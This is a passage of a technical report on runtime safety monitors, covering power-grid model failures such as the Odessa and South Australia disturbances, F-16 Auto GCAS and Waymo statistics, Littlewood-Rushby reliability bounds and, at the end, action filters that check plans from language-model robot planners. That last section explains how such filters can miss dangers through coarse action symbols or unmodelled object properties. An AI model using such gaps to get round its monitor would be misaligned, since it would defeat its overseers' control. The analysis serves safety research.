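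The regulator, the CNMC, maintains in its *Informe de recomendaciones y medidas propuestas a raíz del incidente eléctrico* (2026) that Spain already had rules and tools to guarantee supply. It has opened about fifty proceedings. According to Qué!'s *Las multas de la CNMC por el gran apagón eléctrico* (2026), it expects to close them in March 2027, with Red Eléctrica's case last. By early December 2026 it had calculated the first fines, for minor infringements. El Español's *La CNMC ya tiene cuantificadas las primeras sanciones por el apagón* (2026) reports that only three cases concern very serious infringements, including those against Iberdrola and Redeia, Red Eléctrica's parent company.

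### Defence plans that respond to voltage

The panel recommends that defence plans detect and respond to fast voltage changes before the standard measures fail. Detection is easier than response because grid operators already measure voltage. EPRI notes that disconnecting either consumers or power stations makes an overvoltage worse, which rules out the two most common emergency measures. A new alarm would therefore achieve little unless the grid also had equipment ready to absorb reactive power.

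Grid operators can switch shunt reactors automatically, as France does with about half of its equipment of this kind. In Sweden in 2022, 35 devices switched automatically during a seven-second fault, and EPRI credits them with helping to prevent a collapse. Spain had unused reactors on 28 April, and 19 seconds passed between the Granada and Badajoz disconnections. That was too little time for people to decide and act, but it may have been enough for an automatic scheme. The grid lost synchronism about three seconds after the Badajoz disconnection.

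An automatic switching scheme that reacted too quickly might have connected and disconnected reactors at the wrong moments during the earlier oscillations, when the voltage swung by as much as 30 kV. Designers would have to test such a scheme against oscillations as well as steady rises in voltage. Machines that adjust their reactive power continuously avoid some of this difficulty, but grid operators have to buy and install them.

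The panel also wants Spain to keep to the European limit of 420 kV. This would leave 15 to 20 kV before generators may disconnect, instead of 5 kV or less. The wider gap would help no matter what makes the voltage rise, even if nobody has identified the cause. Keeping to the limit would require more equipment or more power stations to hold the voltage down on ordinary days.

The panel also recommends investigating every unexpected disconnection of a generator, even when it does no harm. A relay with a bad setting may trip several times without causing harm before it contributes to a blackout, so these investigations could find faults that no simulation includes. The recommendations are voluntary, however, and the panel has no mandate to monitor whether anyone follows them. Balkan Green Energy News reports that a separate ENTSO-E investigation found that overvoltage also caused a blackout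 in North Macedonia.

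## Field measurements: grid models compared with recorded disturbances

After a disturbance on a power grid, engineers can replay it in their planning model. They set the simulated grid to the conditions just before the event, apply the same fault, and compare the result with recordings. This test can reveal errors that nobody introduced on purpose, unlike the experiments with deliberately wrong models. North American engineers have used it on disturbances in which solar and wind farms unexpectedly cut their output, and the simulations often did not match the recordings.

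ERCOT, which operates most of the Texas grid, uses its planning models to calculate operating limits, and its control room keeps the grid within them. These limits serve the same purpose as the safe set of a runtime monitor. If the model omits a way for generators to disconnect, the grid can be within its limits and still be in danger.

### Why inverters are hard to model

Inverters are electronics that convert the direct current from solar panels and batteries into the grid's alternating current. Many wind turbines use them too. A traditional generator is a heavy spinning machine, and MRO's *Inverter-Based Resource Performance and Modeling* explains that engineers could rely on its predictable physical response. An inverter's response to a sudden drop in voltage depends largely on its software settings, which determine whether it keeps supplying current, how much reactive power it adds,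 and when it disconnects. Two identical inverters with different settings can therefore respond differently to the same fault.

Ride-through means that a generator stays connected during a disturbance. Engineers have two main ways to simulate it. Most planning studies use positive-sequence simulation, which replaces the voltage waves with averaged values and advances in steps of about a quarter of a cycle, or about four milliseconds on North America's 60-hertz grids. Electromagnetic transient (EMT) simulation calculates the waves themselves in much finer steps, but it needs more computing time and more detailed models from manufacturers.

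### Ten disturbances that the models did not predict

NERC, the body responsible for the reliability of the North American grid, has analysed ten large disturbances since 2016 in which inverter-based plants unexpectedly lost output. NERC (2025) puts the combined loss at nearly 15,000 MW, about 10,000 MW of it between 2020 and 2024. According to NERC's industry alert *Inverter-Based Resource Performance and Modeling* (2025), planning studies had not predicted the events, and NERC could not reproduce them afterwards in its own studies.

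Failing to reproduce a recorded disturbance is stronger evidence against a grid model than failing to predict one. A planning study can miss an event because nobody thought to simulate that fault. In a replay, the engineers already know which fault occurred and where, so a large difference between the simulation and the recording points to the model or its input data.

The 15,000 MW is the total across ten separate events. NERC chose these events because something had gone wrong, so they show that the models' errors can be large but not how often the models are right.

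### Odessa 2021: protections missing from the models

On 9 May 2021, a surge arrester failed at a gas-fired power station near Odessa, Texas. Relays cleared the fault within three cycles, a twentieth of a second. The station lost 192 MW. Solar farms up to 200 miles away lost another 1,112 MW, although clearing the fault had not disconnected any of them from the grid.

NERC and Texas RE's *Odessa Disturbance* (2021) traces the losses of solar output to protective functions and control settings inside the plants. It also assesses which of these each of the two kinds of simulation can represent.

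| Cause | Solar output lost (MW) | Positive-sequence simulation | EMT simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverters lost track of the grid's timing | 389 | No | Yes |
| Brief overvoltage at the inverters | 269 | No | Yes |
| Inverters paused, then recovered slowly | 153 | Yes | Yes |
| Brief overvoltage at relays on the plant's internal lines | 147 | No | Yes |
| Inverters measured the frequency wrongly | 48 | No | Yes |
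| A relay on an internal line measured too low a frequency | 21 | No | No |
| Unknown or not analysed | 85 | | |

Positive-sequence simulation cannot accurately represent the causes of 874 MW (79%) of these losses, so no choice of settings would have enabled it to predict them.

The largest loss came from the phase-locked loop, the software that keeps an inverter in time with the grid's voltage wave. A fault can shift that wave suddenly. Some inverters shut down if the shift reached about 10 degrees (less than half a millisecond) and waited five minutes before restarting. Their manufacturer later said that other protections were enough to prevent damage and that it would disable this one if a plant's owner asked.

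In the second group, the inverters helped cause the overvoltage that disconnected them. They injected reactive current during the fault to support the low voltage, as their settings required. When the fault cleared, they kept injecting it for a moment, which pushed the voltage at their terminals above 1.3 times normal. They then shut down because of a limit that the manufacturer had fixed in their software and that plant staff could not change.

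The relay in the last row of known causes had an error in its sensed state. It measured a frequency of 57.5 cycles per second, while the grid's actual frequency never fell below about 59.8. The manufacturer recommended that such a relay wait at least five cycles before tripping, but the plant had set the delay to zero.

ERCOT had EMT models for 15 of the 18 affected solar plants, but the models supplied by the plants' owners appeared to lack the relevant thresholds, time limits and fixed logic. When the report was published, ERCOT had not yet validated these models or compared every model with its plant's recorded behaviour, so the report doesn't give the error for each plant.

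NERC and Texas RE argue that detailed studies before the plants were connected should have found all of these problems. If they are right, the problems came from a failure to model known mechanisms. But they also acknowledge that thorough studies conflict with the wish to connect new plants quickly, and that an EMT simulation of the whole Texas grid would be a major undertaking.

### Odessa 2022: why the repairs were not enough

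On 4 June 2022, another arrester failed near Odessa, and relays again cleared the fault within three cycles. The grid lost 2,560 MW of generation, including 1,709 MW at 14 solar sites (Gravois, 2022, *2022 Odessa Disturbance Update*). Texas had been adding solar farms quickly, which may explain part of the increase since 2021.

Three of the affected plants or pairs of plants had made repairs after the first event. All three lost output again.

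| Plant | Loss in 2021 (MW) and cause | Repair before June 2022 | Loss in 2022 (MW) and cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 150, lost track of the grid's timing | Disabled that protection | 133, a separate protection against phase jumps |
| K/L | 153, inverters paused and recovered slowly | Replaced the plant controller | 131, ride-through function off, with a loss of auxiliary power |
| M | 147, overvoltage relays | Disabled that protection | 147, ride-through function off and slow recovery |

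Together they lost 450 MW in 2021 and 411 MW in 2022. The repairs may still have fixed the problems they were meant to address. None of the 2022 losses came from the phase-locked loop protection, and the site with the largest loss in 2021 (239 MW) does not appear among the sites affected in 2022.

A recording can show which protection shut an inverter down, but not which others would have done so a moment later. Suppose one protection in an inverter trips at a phase shift of 10 degrees and another at 15. A fault that shifts the phase by 20 degrees may trip the first before the second acts. Engineers who add only the first protection to their model can reproduce the recording perfectly. If they then disable that protection in the plant, the updated model predicts that the plant will survive the next such fault, but the second protection shuts it down. This would explain what happened at plant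 B, although the recordings do not prove it.

There had been an early warning of this in 2021. One plant tripped because of its phase-locked loop in May and because of excessive current in June, while its owner was updating the inverters. At the time, NERC and Texas RE questioned whether removing one kind of trip would help if another took its place.

The correction was also slow. Two other pairs of plants had tripped on overvoltage in 2021, and almost 13 months later their owners were still modelling a change to the inverters' reactive current. Before they had made the change, the second disturbance triggered the plants' phase-jump protection, which cut another 252 MW. That protection exists mainly to keep workers safe on local distribution lines, and the manufacturer said that large plants on the transmission grid did not need it.

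Another 198 MW disconnected because the voltage on the direct-current side of the inverters became unbalanced. The manufacturer wrote a software update to prevent this. According to Gravois, the owners did not need to submit new models after installing it, because the models did not include the direct-current side. The update may have made the grid safer, but the models still omitted the part of the inverter where the fault occurred.

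### Settings in the plants and settings in the models

The Odessa reports cover only the plants that performed abnormally. To find out how common modelling errors were, NERC asked owners of inverter-based plants to report their settings and submit their models in June 2024. Henry and Penney (2025), in *NERC Update to IBRWG*, count responses from 1,601 facilities totalling more than 185,461 MW. NERC had to extend the deadline by two months, and in its May 2025 alert it still called the rate of submission "extremely low".

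NERC compared the equipment settings that owners of 150 plants reported with the settings in their models. It also checked the models that planners use for each large interconnected grid. The table shows how often the values matched.

| Setting | Owner's model file | Grid-wide model |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the plant responds to frequency | 87% | 87% |
| Strength of response to high frequency | 40% | 30% |
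| Strength of response to low frequency | 41% | 46% |
| Frequency below which it responds | 42% | 35% |
| Frequency above which it responds | 40% | 33% |
| Voltage at which low-voltage ride-through begins | 38% | 27% |
| Voltage at which high-voltage ride-through begins | 52% | 37% |

The models usually showed correctly whether a plant responds to frequency, but they were much less often correct about how or when it responds. Comparing two copies of a model would not have revealed these errors. For the start of low-voltage ride-through, the model setting that owners entered in NERC's form matched their model file 93% of the time, but the equipment setting they reported matched that file only 38% of the time.

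Some of the mismatches may be survey errors, because many owners did not have their settings available and relied on manufacturers or consultants to fill in the form. The percentages also don't measure how far apart the values were, and a small difference might not matter. But owners who could not find their settings were probably less likely to respond, so the plants missing from the sample may have worse models. The figures are good evidence of widespread disagreement between records and models, but they don't measure how often a simulation would give the wrong answer.

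About two-thirds of the protection settings in the 2024 responses did not use the inverters' full capability, so plants could disconnect when their equipment was in no danger. NERC (2023) summarises an earlier survey that found about 5,200 MW of plants with protection settings inside the "no trip zone", the range of voltages and frequencies in which protection should not disconnect a plant. North American planners, like Spain's, therefore cannot assume that every plant follows the rules.

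### South Australia 2016: a limit on repeated disturbances

A grid model can match every earlier recording and still omit the function that causes a blackout. On 28 September 2016, tornadoes damaged transmission lines in South Australia and caused six voltage dips within about two minutes. The Australian Energy Market Operator, which runs the grid there, explained in its 2017 report on the blackout that software in many wind turbines cut their output once the number of dips in that time exceeded a preset limit.

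Wind farms lost 456 MW in less than seven seconds. The main link to neighbouring Victoria had to make up the difference and became so overloaded that protection disconnected it. About 850,000 customers lost power. The operator's models did not include the turbines' limit on repeated voltage dips, so they could not have predicted how the turbines would respond.

Replaying a single dip would not have exposed the omission. If the software allows five dips, models with and without the limit make the same prediction until the sixth, so even a thousand recordings of isolated dips would support both equally well. Engineers could have found the limit by asking the manufacturer or reading the software's settings, but only if they knew such a function might exist.

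The operator learned from the statewide blackout that the turbines could ride through only a limited number of voltage dips. The wind farms then changed their settings so that the turbines could ride through as many dips as had occurred in that event, which removed the immediate danger.

### The 2025 alert and the new rules

NERC issued its May 2025 alert at its highest level, "essential actions". It asked grid companies to publish clear requirements for how inverters must behave during and after a disturbance. It asked planners to check that models represent the installed equipment and to compare existing plants' performance with their models. It also asked plant owners to keep records of their settings and to report changes before making them.

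According to the alert, owners should make sure that updates to firmware, the software built into the equipment, do not reset control settings to factory defaults. Owners had to answer NERC's questions by August 2025, but they face no penalty under the alert for failing to carry out the actions.

Two of the questions were whether owners had processes for comparing a plant's behaviour with its model after an event, and for reporting changes that affect performance. Henry (2025), in *Update on NERC IBR-Related Activities*, presented results for both in September. No public summary of the answers appears to be as detailed as the one for the 2024 survey. In February 2026, Texas RE, the regional reliability body, still planned to follow up on the responses (ERCOT, *IBRWG Meeting Minutes*, 2026).

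Binding rules are arriving more slowly. In 2023, the US energy regulator FERC ordered NERC to write new standards for inverter-based plants. According to Henry, the ride-through standard takes effect on 1 October 2026. FERC (2026) reports that NERC asked for approval of five more standards in November 2025. These cover verifying individual plants' models, validating whole-grid models and building models in a uniform way, according to ERCOT's *IBRWG Update* (2026). The standards for how planners should use the models in their studies were still being drafted in early 2026.

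### What a monitor inherits from its model

A monitor that relies on a grid model misses whatever the model omits. In June 2022, the fault near Odessa directly disconnected 542 MW. A monitor that allowed only for that loss would have missed another 2,018 MW.

A firmware update can also make a model wrong after engineers have validated it. Suppose an update lowers an inverter's overvoltage threshold from 1.4 times normal to 1.2. The plant's output stays the same in ordinary operation, so routine measurements do not reveal the change. The first evidence may come when a fault raises the voltage to 1.3 times normal and the plant disconnects. The delivery robot had the same problem with its brakes, because driving at a steady speed does not test grip.

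Grids have a practical advantage over many other machines because faults are common, most do not cause a blackout, and engineers can use recordings of each one to correct their models and the plants. The Texas grid survived both Odessa disturbances, and its engineers used them to identify many bad settings. ERCOT reports that ride-through failures in 2025 all stayed below 500 MW, much less than in 2021 or 2022. This is encouraging, but it does not prove that the repairs caused the improvement, because the faults in 2025 may have been milder or further from the vulnerable plants.

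However, routine correction depends on good recordings. After the 2021 event, only one plant could supply detailed measurements from inside its inverters. In 2022, one plant's controller had overwritten the inverters' logs, and another's fault codes were mislabelled, so engineers could not tell why either had lost output. The manufacturer of both plants' inverters had gone out of business. Many owners did not notice that their plants had behaved abnormally until ERCOT contacted them, and some replied that the plants had "operated as designed".

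Engineers also need to apply what they learn to other plants before the next disturbance. NERC had seen the phase-locked loop problem in several events before Odessa and had recommended a remedy. Many owners knew of its guidelines but did not follow them. When new equipment is connected, engineers may have to start this process again. NERC's *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026) is another highest-level alert, this time about data centres. Through an earlier alert, NERC had found that the companies concerned generally lacked sufficient processes for such large loads.

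While operators look for the remaining errors in the model, they can protect the grid by keeping more power in reserve than the model requires. An extra 1,000 MW helps replace lost generation regardless of which protection system disconnected it. The extra reserve costs money every day, and it does not help against a rise in voltage like the one in the Iberian blackout.

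## Reliability statistics and service records

To measure how often a monitor works, an operator has to count both the times it was needed and the times it prevented harm. Few operators publish both numbers, and the rate cannot be worked out from accident reports.

### The F-16's automatic ground-collision system

The US Air Force has flown F-16s with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) since 2014. Here the primary controller is a human pilot. The system guards against crashes in which pilots fly a working aircraft into the ground because they have passed out, become disoriented or focused too hard on a target. Lockheed Martin's *Saving the Good Guys with Auto GCAS Technology* cites Air Force statistics showing that such crashes account for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths.

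The system combines navigation data, a model of how the aircraft can manoeuvre, and a stored digital terrain map. When it predicts a crash, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, or five times the force of gravity. The pilot can override it.

Earlier systems reacted at a fixed altitude, which can be too low in a fast, steep dive. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Auto GCAS instead calculates the time to impact and intervenes only at the last moment. Waiting that long lets pilots fly low without constant interruptions, but it leaves little room for errors in the model.

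A rough calculation shows how little. If an aircraft dives at speed *v* and angle *θ*, and its pull-up follows part of a circle, it loses a height of about

*v*²(1 − cos *θ*)/*a*

where *a* is the acceleration that bends its path upwards. At 200 metres per second and 45 degrees, a 5 g pull gives an *a* of about 39 metres per second squared, because gravity cancels 1 g, and the aircraft loses about 300 metres. If it could manage only 4 g, it would lose about 400. A map that showed a ridge 100 metres too low would use up the same amount of room.

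### Counting saves and failures

Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, credits it with saving 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. The official count in the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* is 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. Neither organisation dates its count or lists crashes in which the system was on board and failed.

Counting a save requires a judgement about what would have happened without the system. Popular Science describes two saves from 2020 in which pilots lost consciousness and the system took over at about 2,600 and 4,000 feet above the ground. Both pilots regained consciousness during the pull-up and helped to complete it. The Air Force credits the system with saving their lives, which seems reasonable because the system had started the recovery without them.

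The laboratory also states that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of these crashes. The saves alone cannot confirm that figure, because twelve successes in a row would show with 95% confidence only that the success rate is above about 78%. Showing with the same confidence that it is above 98% would take 149 successes in a row.

Flight tests provide more trials. Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery* reports 1,670 automatic pull-ups on 103 flights without a failure. If every pull-up were an independent trial, this would put the failure rate below about 1 in 560 with 95% confidence. But each flight averaged about 16 pull-ups, which shared an aircraft, its sensors and the weather. Treating each flight as a single trial raises this limit to about 1 in 35. The tests are good evidence that the system can do what its model requires, but weaker evidence about wrong maps or damaged aircraft, unless the test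 team included those too.

Some F-16s crashed because they did not have the system. According to Edwards Air Force Base, Auto GCAS could have saved the test pilot and photographer killed in a 2001 crash. Taiwan lost an F-16V at sea in January 2026 while it was still waiting for the system. An article in the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報, *F-16「自動防撞地系統」測試中 我曾call美空軍上將要求「加速」* (2026), reports that Taiwan then asked the US Air Force to speed up the work, and that both sides have been testing new flight software since July. These losses are evidence of slow installation rather than of an unreliable monitor.

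Cohen (2024), in *Power outage downed US F-16 jet in 2023 crash in South Korea*, reports that an F-16C crashed in a field after partially losing power. Whether or not that aircraft carried Auto GCAS, a monitor that relies on working electronics and normal aircraft performance offers little protection against mechanical or electrical failures.

The service record also covers more than one version of the system. Air Education and Training Command's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) describes continuing upgrades, and Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS* reports that the Navy will install the system on two other aircraft types. Each type needs its own model of how it manoeuvres, so the F-16's record supports the general design more than it supports the new manoeuvre models.

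### Waymo's crash rate measures the whole car

Driverless cars have a much longer record. Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. They were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, regardless of who was at fault, which is 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. Over the whole distance, that is about 180 injury crashes instead of 1,020.

Waymo adjusts human drivers' crash rate to match the parts of each city where its cars drive. It also raises the rate to account for the roughly 32% of injury crashes that drivers do not report to the police. Without that second adjustment, the reduction would still be about 74%.

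An outside analysis by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation, found a similar effect. IIHS removed duplicate reports and crashes too minor for a person to report. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports an 81% reduction in injury crashes over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. IIHS could not calculate rates for other companies because they report crashes but not mileage.

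These figures are strong evidence that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers where they operate. They do not show how much of the improvement comes from runtime monitors, because Waymo's software does all the driving and the comparison also reflects the cars' sensors, help from remote workers, and the absence of drunk or tired drivers.

Two cars could both have 0.67 injury crashes per million miles even if, without their monitors, the first would have 0.70 and the second would have 3. The monitor prevents about 4% of crashes in the first car and 78% in the second, but the crash rates don't show this difference. To measure it, a company would have to switch the monitor off in some cars, which would be dangerous on public roads, or simulate what would have happened without each intervention. A simulation relies on another model, which may have the same gaps as the monitor's model.

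Injury rates also leave out failures that injure nobody, such as most of the incidents in which Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes or blocked junctions. The human benchmark excludes freeways. Even a large difference between Waymo's rate of fatal accidents and that of human drivers would still be hard to measure, because so few are expected. Bloomfield and Rushby put the US rate at a little over ten fatal accidents per billion miles, so human drivers would have about three in the distance Waymo has covered.

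### What a "possibly perfect" monitor adds

When direct measurements are unavailable, engineers can try to calculate how much a monitor helps. The obvious method is to multiply the controller's failure rate by the monitor's. If each fails on 1 in 1,000 occasions, both should fail on 1 in a million.

Multiplying the failure rates of the controller and the monitor gives the correct joint failure rate only if their failures are independent, but some situations are usually hard for both. Suppose 1% of situations are hard, and the controller and the monitor each fail in a tenth of those and nowhere else. Each then fails in 1 in 1,000 situations overall. Even if their failures within the hard situations are unrelated, they fail together in 1 in 10,000 situations, a hundred times the 1 in 1,000,000 obtained by multiplying their overall rates.

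*Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) offers a way to avoid this problem for very simple monitors. The idea goes back to the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, which has two systems that can each shut down the reactor. One runs about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to claim it has no faults. The other is hard-wired and so simple that it might have no design faults.

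Instead of asking how often the monitor fails, Littlewood and Rushby ask how likely it is to contain any fault that could ever make it fail. They call a monitor without such a fault "perfect". Their argument has three steps:

1. Both can fail together only if the controller fails and the monitor is imperfect, because a perfect monitor would catch the failure.
2. In the worst case, an imperfect monitor misses every one of the controller's failures.
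3. The monitor is either perfect or not, and this does not change from one occasion to the next. If the two probabilities are known, a failure of the controller on one occasion therefore reveals nothing about whether the monitor is perfect, and multiplying them is valid.

The result is

P(both fail) ≤ *p*_A × *p*_B

where *p*_A is the probability that the controller fails on a given occasion and *p*_B is the probability that the monitor is imperfect. If *p*_A is 1 in 1,000 and *p*_B is 1 in 100, the bound is 1 in 100,000. An engineer can support a small *p*_B with a machine-checked proof, so the result gives the proofs described earlier a place in a reliability estimate.

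In practice, nobody knows the two probabilities exactly, and one mistake can make both estimates too low. For example, the engineers may have misunderstood what the whole system has to do. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a term *C* for faults common to both parts:

P(both fail) ≤ *C* + *p*_A × *p*_B

They suggest 1 in 100,000 as a cautious value for *C*, which is also the lowest figure that British nuclear guidance recommends for common-cause faults. This doubles the bound in the example to 2 in 100,000. If better engineering reduced both *p*_A and *p*_B to 1 in 10,000, their product would be only 1 in 100 million, but the total would stay just above 1 in 100,000, almost all of it from common-cause failure.

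### When the danger is outside the monitor's requirements

A perfect monitor is correct only against its requirements, so Littlewood and Rushby warn that it "is only as good as the properties that it monitors". Those properties match the real danger better on some occasions than on others, so Littlewood and Rushby treat the match as a question of reliability.

In 1997, an Airbus A300 stalled and rolled at more than 40 degrees per second. One of its monitors treated roll rates that high as a sign of faulty data. The monitor worked exactly as its requirements specified and triggered a reset, which blanked the pilots' main displays while they were trying to recover.

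Littlewood and Rushby do not calculate what happens when a known share of the controller's failures lies outside the monitor's model, but their bound is easy to extend. Let *u* be that share, and assume that the monitor catches none of those failures. The bound becomes

P(both fail) ≤ *p*_A × (*u* + (1 − *u*) × *p*_B)

If *u* is 20% and the other values stay at 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, the result is 0.001 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.01) = 0.000208, or about 2 in 10,000, roughly 20 times the original bound. The next table repeats the calculation for other shares, leaving out *C*.

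| Share of failures outside the model | Bound with *p*_B = 1 in 100 (per million occasions) | Bound with a perfect monitor (per million occasions) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 0 |
| 1% | 20 | 10 |
| 5% | 60 | 50 |
| 20% | 208 | 200 |
| 50% | 505 | 500 |

Without a monitor, the controller fails 1,000 times per million occasions. If 20% of those failures lie outside the plant model, even a perfect monitor would leave 200. Further proofs about the monitor's software could lower the bound only from 208 to 200. Engineers would gain far more by widening the model, if they could find out what it omits.

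False alarms reduce the monitor's credit further. In Littlewood and Rushby's full formula, the risk also includes the rate of false alarms multiplied by the harm each one does. That harm is small when an alarm only prompts a pilot to check the fuel, but much larger when the monitor blanks the displays during a stall or stops a car on a busy road.

### Guards with and without learned perception

The size of *u* depends partly on where the monitor gets its information. Bloomfield and Rushby call a system "assuredly guarded" if its monitor uses no machine learning to perceive the surroundings or choose a response. In an "unassuredly guarded" system, the monitor depends on machine learning, usually for perception.

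One example of an assured guard is a geofence, a boundary that an unmanned aircraft must not cross. A learned controller may fly the aircraft freely inside the boundary. An ordinary navigation system checks the position, and an ordinary guidance system takes over if the aircraft is about to leave. Engineers can analyse both systems thoroughly, so a small *p*_B is plausible. However, a geofence protects only people and property outside it, and does not prevent collisions with other aircraft inside it.

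A self-driving car's software usually learns to recognise pedestrians and other vehicles from examples. A monitor can check each planned movement with verified braking equations, but if it uses the same learned perception as the controller, neither will react to a pedestrian whom that perception misses.

Engineers could give the car a simpler guard, such as radar with conventional software that triggers the emergency brake, which would come closer to an assured guard but cover fewer dangers. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a study that sorted 5.9 million accidents involving human drivers into 37 categories, only some of which are forward collisions. They also cite tests by the American Automobile Association in which automatic emergency braking helped somewhat against rear-end collisions but not at all against sideways collisions at junctions. A simple guard may also brake for a harmless object,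 such as a cardboard box.

Bloomfield and Rushby recommend combining the two kinds of guard. Nuclear power stations already work in layers. A control system runs the plant, a limitation system corrects it when it drifts towards danger, and a shutdown system acts as the last resort. In a car, a guard with its own learned perception could handle most problems gently, so the emergency brake would rarely have to act. The strongest safety claim would still rest on the emergency brake and would cover only the dangers it can detect.

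Giving the controller and the monitor separate perception systems would probably help too. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that diverse systems are generally more reliable than single ones, but they see no feasible way to prove that two of them fail independently. Tests can support only modest confidence that they do.

### Why the unmodelled share grows among serious failures

Situations outside the monitor's model may be rare and still cause most of the controller's failures. Suppose a car meets a million situations, of which 10,000 (1%) are outside the model. Its controller fails in 1 of every 10,000 modelled situations and in 1 of every 50 unmodelled ones. That makes 99 failures in modelled situations and 200 in unmodelled ones, so the unmodelled share of failures, *u*, is about 67%.

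Developers then train the controller on more everyday driving and cut its ordinary failure rate to 1 in 100,000. It now has about 10 ordinary failures but still 200 unusual ones, so *u* rises to about 95%. The training makes the car safer, but the monitor now contributes much less. A perfect monitor would have prevented 99 of the 299 failures before the training, but would prevent only 10 of the 210 afterwards.

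These numbers are invented, but common-cause failure is a reason to expect the same pattern in real machines. The designers of the controller and the monitor often work from the same requirements, test data and ideas about what can happen. They can train the controller to avoid a danger they foresee and program the monitor to catch it, but neither part is likely to handle a danger that nobody foresees. The failures that remain after development and testing are therefore more likely than average to lie outside the monitor's model.

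More testing may shrink this remainder only slowly. Bloomfield and Rushby observe that difficult cases in driving do not seem to become less frequent as developers work through them, because there are so many kinds, each rare. They doubt that any test set would have included a pedestrian thrown under the wheels, as in the Cruise accident.

The argument is weaker where the controller and the monitor fail for unrelated reasons. In the F-16, the most common cause of pilot failure is loss of consciousness, which does not corrupt the navigation data or terrain map that Auto GCAS uses. This independence probably explains much of the system's success. A monitor that shares a camera and training data with the controller it supervises can fail for the same reasons as the controller.

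### What operators would need to record

A long record without failures is more informative when engineers already have good reasons to trust the design. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that a period without failure, on its own, gives only an even chance of another equally long one, but if engineers are already 95% confident that the system has no faults, ten more such periods are likely. The calculation still assumes that future conditions will resemble past ones, so it is of little use when a software update or a new city introduces a danger absent from the record.

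Near misses happen more often than accidents. A company might require its cars to stay at least one metre from pedestrians and count how often they come closer. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend such counts as early warnings that a car's sensors or the safety case for the whole fleet may be deficient. But a car that fails to detect a pedestrian will not record the near miss, so someone has to check a sample of the recordings with other sensors or by eye.

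Operators could also estimate *u* directly. For each serious failure of the primary controller, investigators would determine whether the monitor's model included the danger and whether the monitor responded in time. They would have to count failures that caused no harm, including those where human intervention or luck prevented an accident. Neither the published counts of F-16 saves nor Waymo's crash rates provide this breakdown.

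## Experiments with action filters for AI-controlled robots

Some robots now take instructions in ordinary language. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, turns a request such as "clear the aisle" into a list of actions, and conventional software carries them out. Engineers cannot fully verify the language model, so several research groups have added an action filter, a runtime monitor that accepts, changes or rejects the actions an AI system proposes. These filters work with symbols such as "drum", "heater" and "beside" rather than the speeds and distances a braking monitor uses. Most of the evidence about action filters comes from simulations.

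### How a filter checks a plan

Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, present a filter called RoboGuard. It works in four steps:

1. Mapping software turns camera and laser data into a graph of objects and places. The graph also records which places connect and which objects the robot can reach from each place.
2. The designer supplies general rules in plain language, such as not harming anyone. A rule-writing language model, which never sees the user's instructions, applies each rule to the current graph. It writes the result in temporal logic, the notation that safety shields use. For example, G ¬goto(region_1) means that the robot must never drive to region 1.
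3. A program translates the planner's proposal into the same notation and checks the sequence of actions against the rules.
4. If the plan satisfies the rules, the robot carries it out. If not, RoboGuard replaces it with one that does.

Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the resulting plan always satisfies the temporal logic formula, whatever the planner proposed. The proof doesn't show that the rule-writing model produced the right formula.

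*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) takes a simpler approach, with rules that each name a trigger, a condition to check and a response. One rule applies whenever a household robot is about to pour something, and it stops the robot if the target is not on a list of things that may get wet, such as houseplants. Other rules can ask the user for permission or make the language model reconsider. Checking the conditions takes about a millisecond, while the robot's software needs almost ten seconds for an average task.

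A filter can miss a danger if one symbol stands for a long series of movements. RoboGuard's planner uses the command "goto" for a whole journey, and other software picks the route, so a rule against driving to the loading bay may not stop the robot from crossing it on the way to the storeroom. *GARV* (2026) addresses this kind of gap by expanding each high-level action into a detailed sequence of events before checking it. *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (2026) instead repeats the safety check at several stages, because long instructions can mix safe and unsafe tasks.

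### A drum beside a heater

Suppose a warehouse robot has to clear an aisle, and the designer's rule is that nothing flammable may stand beside a heater. The mapping software finds a steel drum and a stack of cardboard in the aisle, and a heater in bay 2. It records the type and place of each object. The filter's table lists cardboard as flammable and steel drums as not flammable, so the filter derives one constraint:

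G ¬place(cardboard_1, bay_2)

The planner proposes four actions:

goto(aisle), pick(drum_1), goto(bay_2), place(drum_1, bay_2)

The plan puts no cardboard in bay 2, so the filter accepts it. But the drum is full of solvent, and vapour leaking from the lid catches fire.

The rule was right and the program checked it correctly, but the model had no symbol for the drum's contents, only one for the drum itself. A perfect predictor using the same rule would have kept the drum away from the heater, so the fault was in the model, not the specification. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of such filters, defines a safety property as a formula over statements about the robot's actions and states, so a formula can't depend on a drum's contents unless some statement describes them.

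The designer could add a "contents" property, but the robot would still have to find out what is in each drum. If the label faces the wall, the filter has to treat the contents as either safe or dangerous. Treating them as dangerous would prevent this fire, but it would also keep every container without a visible label away from heaters. The next accident might depend on a different property, such as a loose lid.

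Wang and colleagues found a similar problem in their tests, where a language model's rule against heating unsuitable objects on a stove did not classify a kettle filled with wine as unsafe to heat. Their handwritten pouring rule has a comparable gap because it checks only the target, so it would let a robot water a houseplant with bleach.

Listing every dangerous combination of objects in advance is impractical. *HomeGuard* (Lu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) argues that the number of possible risks grows too quickly in rooms full of objects. A kitchen with 50 objects has 1,225 pairs, and whether a pair is dangerous can depend on what each object is made of, how hot it is and what it contains.

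### What the tests measured

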